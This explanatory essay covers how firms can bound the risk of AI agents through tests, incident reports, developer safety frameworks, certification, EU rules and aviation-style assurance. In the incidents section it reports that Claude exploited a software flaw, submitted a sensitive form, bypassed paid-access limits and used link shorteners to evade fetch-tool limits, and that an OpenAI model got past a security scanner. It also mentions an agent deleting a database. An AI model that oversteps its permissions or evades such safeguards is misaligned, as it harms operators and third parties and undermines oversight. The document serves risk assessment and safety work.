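> Until 31 March 2027, British customer-service staff may use release 4.2 for their usual requests. Wrong payments can cost at most £5,000 per top-up, and misaddressed emails can expose at most 20 customers a day. This approval ends early if the model, tools, rules or users change, or if anyone reports a successful attack.

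### Learning from use and from incidents

The trial will also check the test result. If the evening reader finds no leak in 6,000 independent tasks, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate falls from 0.57% to 0.05%, or to 0.08% if the reader notices only 60% of leaks. If three leaks turn up in the first 100 tasks, the firm should stop the trial and look for the cause, because three or more would occur only about 2% of the time at a true rate of 0.57%.

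Incidents can reveal hazards that nobody had thought to test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
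- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages.

Some of the cases involved US government agency websites, and Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. The last behaviour is an example of what a coverage table can miss, because a tester might check whether Claude obeys the fetch tool's limits without thinking to test shortened links.

A month earlier, Anthropic had judged that the misconduct in its more serious security incidents was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases show that Claude also overstepped its limits outside those incidents, and a firm that had read only the forecast would have had no reason to watch for this. The cases don't refute the forecast, since Anthropic considers them significantly less severe.

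Incident reports include only what somebody noticed, and they don't give a rate without the number of tasks. People can also dismiss correct warnings. When monitors flagged faulty training environments at Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes wrongly treated the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A firm should have a second reviewer check a sample of dismissed warnings.

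Developers also turn incidents into tests. OpenAI describes a model that took a series of steps to get past a security scanner and explained why, both to the user and in its reasoning. Each step could look acceptable, although nobody would have approved the outcome. OpenAI paused internal use of the model, built new evaluations from incidents like this one and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. A good score on these evaluations is weak evidence about the next incident, as with any tests used for tuning.

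### How developers now argue for safety

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results). The company treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

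OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides the work into three stages. OpenAI reviews a model before it moves to the next stage. During research, the company contains the model in isolated environments. When its staff begin to use the model, the company tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely. After public release, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

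This order makes sense because the evidence changes from one stage to the next. Containment can work even if the model behaves badly, so it suits a model that nobody has tested much. Staff can't do useful work with a model that is cut off from everything, so once they start using it, the argument relies more on alignment tests and monitoring, both of which are uncertain.

Some of the new measures are specific enough to check. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which a tester can time. But the coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds, so stopping within 35 seconds limits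 long-running harm but does little about a single destructive call.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, people inside the company decide whether the argument is good enough. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. These people know the system well, but they work for or govern a company that wants to release it, which is one reason to involve outsiders.

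### What outside certification adds

An outside auditor can check that a vendor does what its documents describe, and can repeat the check on a schedule the vendor doesn't control. The AIUC-1 certification for AI agents involves annual audits and quarterly retests. Its requirements cover six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. They include outside tests of whether an agent resists attacks and whether it produces harmful outputs, invents answers or makes unsafe tool calls.

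The mark means that the system the vendor submitted met those requirements when the auditors and testers examined it. It does not establish an upper limit on how often the agent causes harm. A vendor that updates its agent every week releases about 13 versions between quarterly tests, and a buyer can't tell from the certificate alone whether any of them differs from the tested version in a way that matters.

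Using an outside tester also doesn't increase the amount of evidence. If 300 trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is the same whether an outside tester or an honest vendor ran them. An outside tester gives the buyer confidence that someone counted the failures properly, but the buyer still needs the test report to find the limit.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will soon require high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state accuracy levels in the instructions, make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and take suitable measures against attacks such as manipulated inputs, but the article sets no maximum rate of harm.

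These duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, reported by the National Law Review in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An assistant that emails customers and pays invoices would usually fall outside both groups, but it would probably count as high-risk if the firm used it to screen job applicants. For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own compliance and must do so again after a substantial modification.

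The model underlying the assistant may be subject to separate rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under California's frontier AI law or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Those rules concern catastrophic and systemic risks, so a model that complies with them can still make ordinary errors, such as sending an invoice to the wrong customer.

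### What aviation certifies

Aviation authorities accept a mixture of tests, design evidence and records of how developers worked. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Developers first work out how serious a failure could be, then assign the software a level from A, where a failure could cause a crash, to E, where it wouldn't affect safety. The standard sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D.

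Developers must link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. At the higher levels, people other than the authors must confirm many of the results. Level A tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a payment gate allows a transfer only if the user's access is active and the total is within the cap. Three tests are enough: one where both conditions are true, one where only the access has ended, and one where only the total is too high.

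DO-178C does not convert all this work into a failure rate, because, as Butler and Finelli calculated, nobody could run enough tests to confirm a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. The process gives authorities reasons to trust the software, but it can't guarantee that the requirements were right. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that worked as Boeing had specified responded to a faulty sensor by pushing their noses down.

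The firm could develop its payment gate in much the same way. It couldn't do this for the judge, because nobody can link the rule about personal data to particular numbers inside a language model. It can still borrow the idea of levels and require stricter evidence for tools that can do more damage.

### Whether a guarantee is too much to ask

No complex technology has a universal guarantee, and a buyer who insists on one may turn down useful protection. Aircraft fly with software that has no proven failure rate. Claude Code's auto mode has no guarantee either, but in Anthropic's August study it let through far fewer dangerous commands than human testers did. A firm that rejected it for that reason could have ended up relying on human review, the less effective safeguard in that study.

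A firm can use an imperfect safeguard without calling it safe. The finding that auto mode missed 11% of these commands, while human testers missed 86%, is a good reason both to adopt it and to keep backups. Calling it safe is a problem because people who believe the claim drop other precautions. Critics of broad safety claims are right about this, and their position doesn't require anyone to switch a safeguard off.

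Even a carefully worded, accurate claim may describe a risk that nobody should accept. A comparative improvement is enough when the firm would otherwise use something worse and can tolerate or reverse the remaining harm. For example, a judge that halves the share of emails sent to the wrong colleague is worth having, unless staff respond by having the assistant send more than twice as many emails.

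Severe harm calls for stricter requirements. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". The email assistant needs a similar distinction. Suppose one kind of wrong transfer would bankrupt the firm, and a new judge cuts its chance from one in 10,000 tasks to one in 100,000. Over 100,000 independent tasks, the firm would still have a 63% chance of going bankrupt. Showing that the chance of bankruptcy over those tasks was at most 5% would take about 5.8 million clean tests. Limiting the account to £5,000 removes the danger with much less work.

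Some irreversible actions, such as sending a legal notice to a customer, have no such limit. A person should approve each of these before the assistant acts. The firm should also keep approval requests rare, because the testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands as they received more requests.
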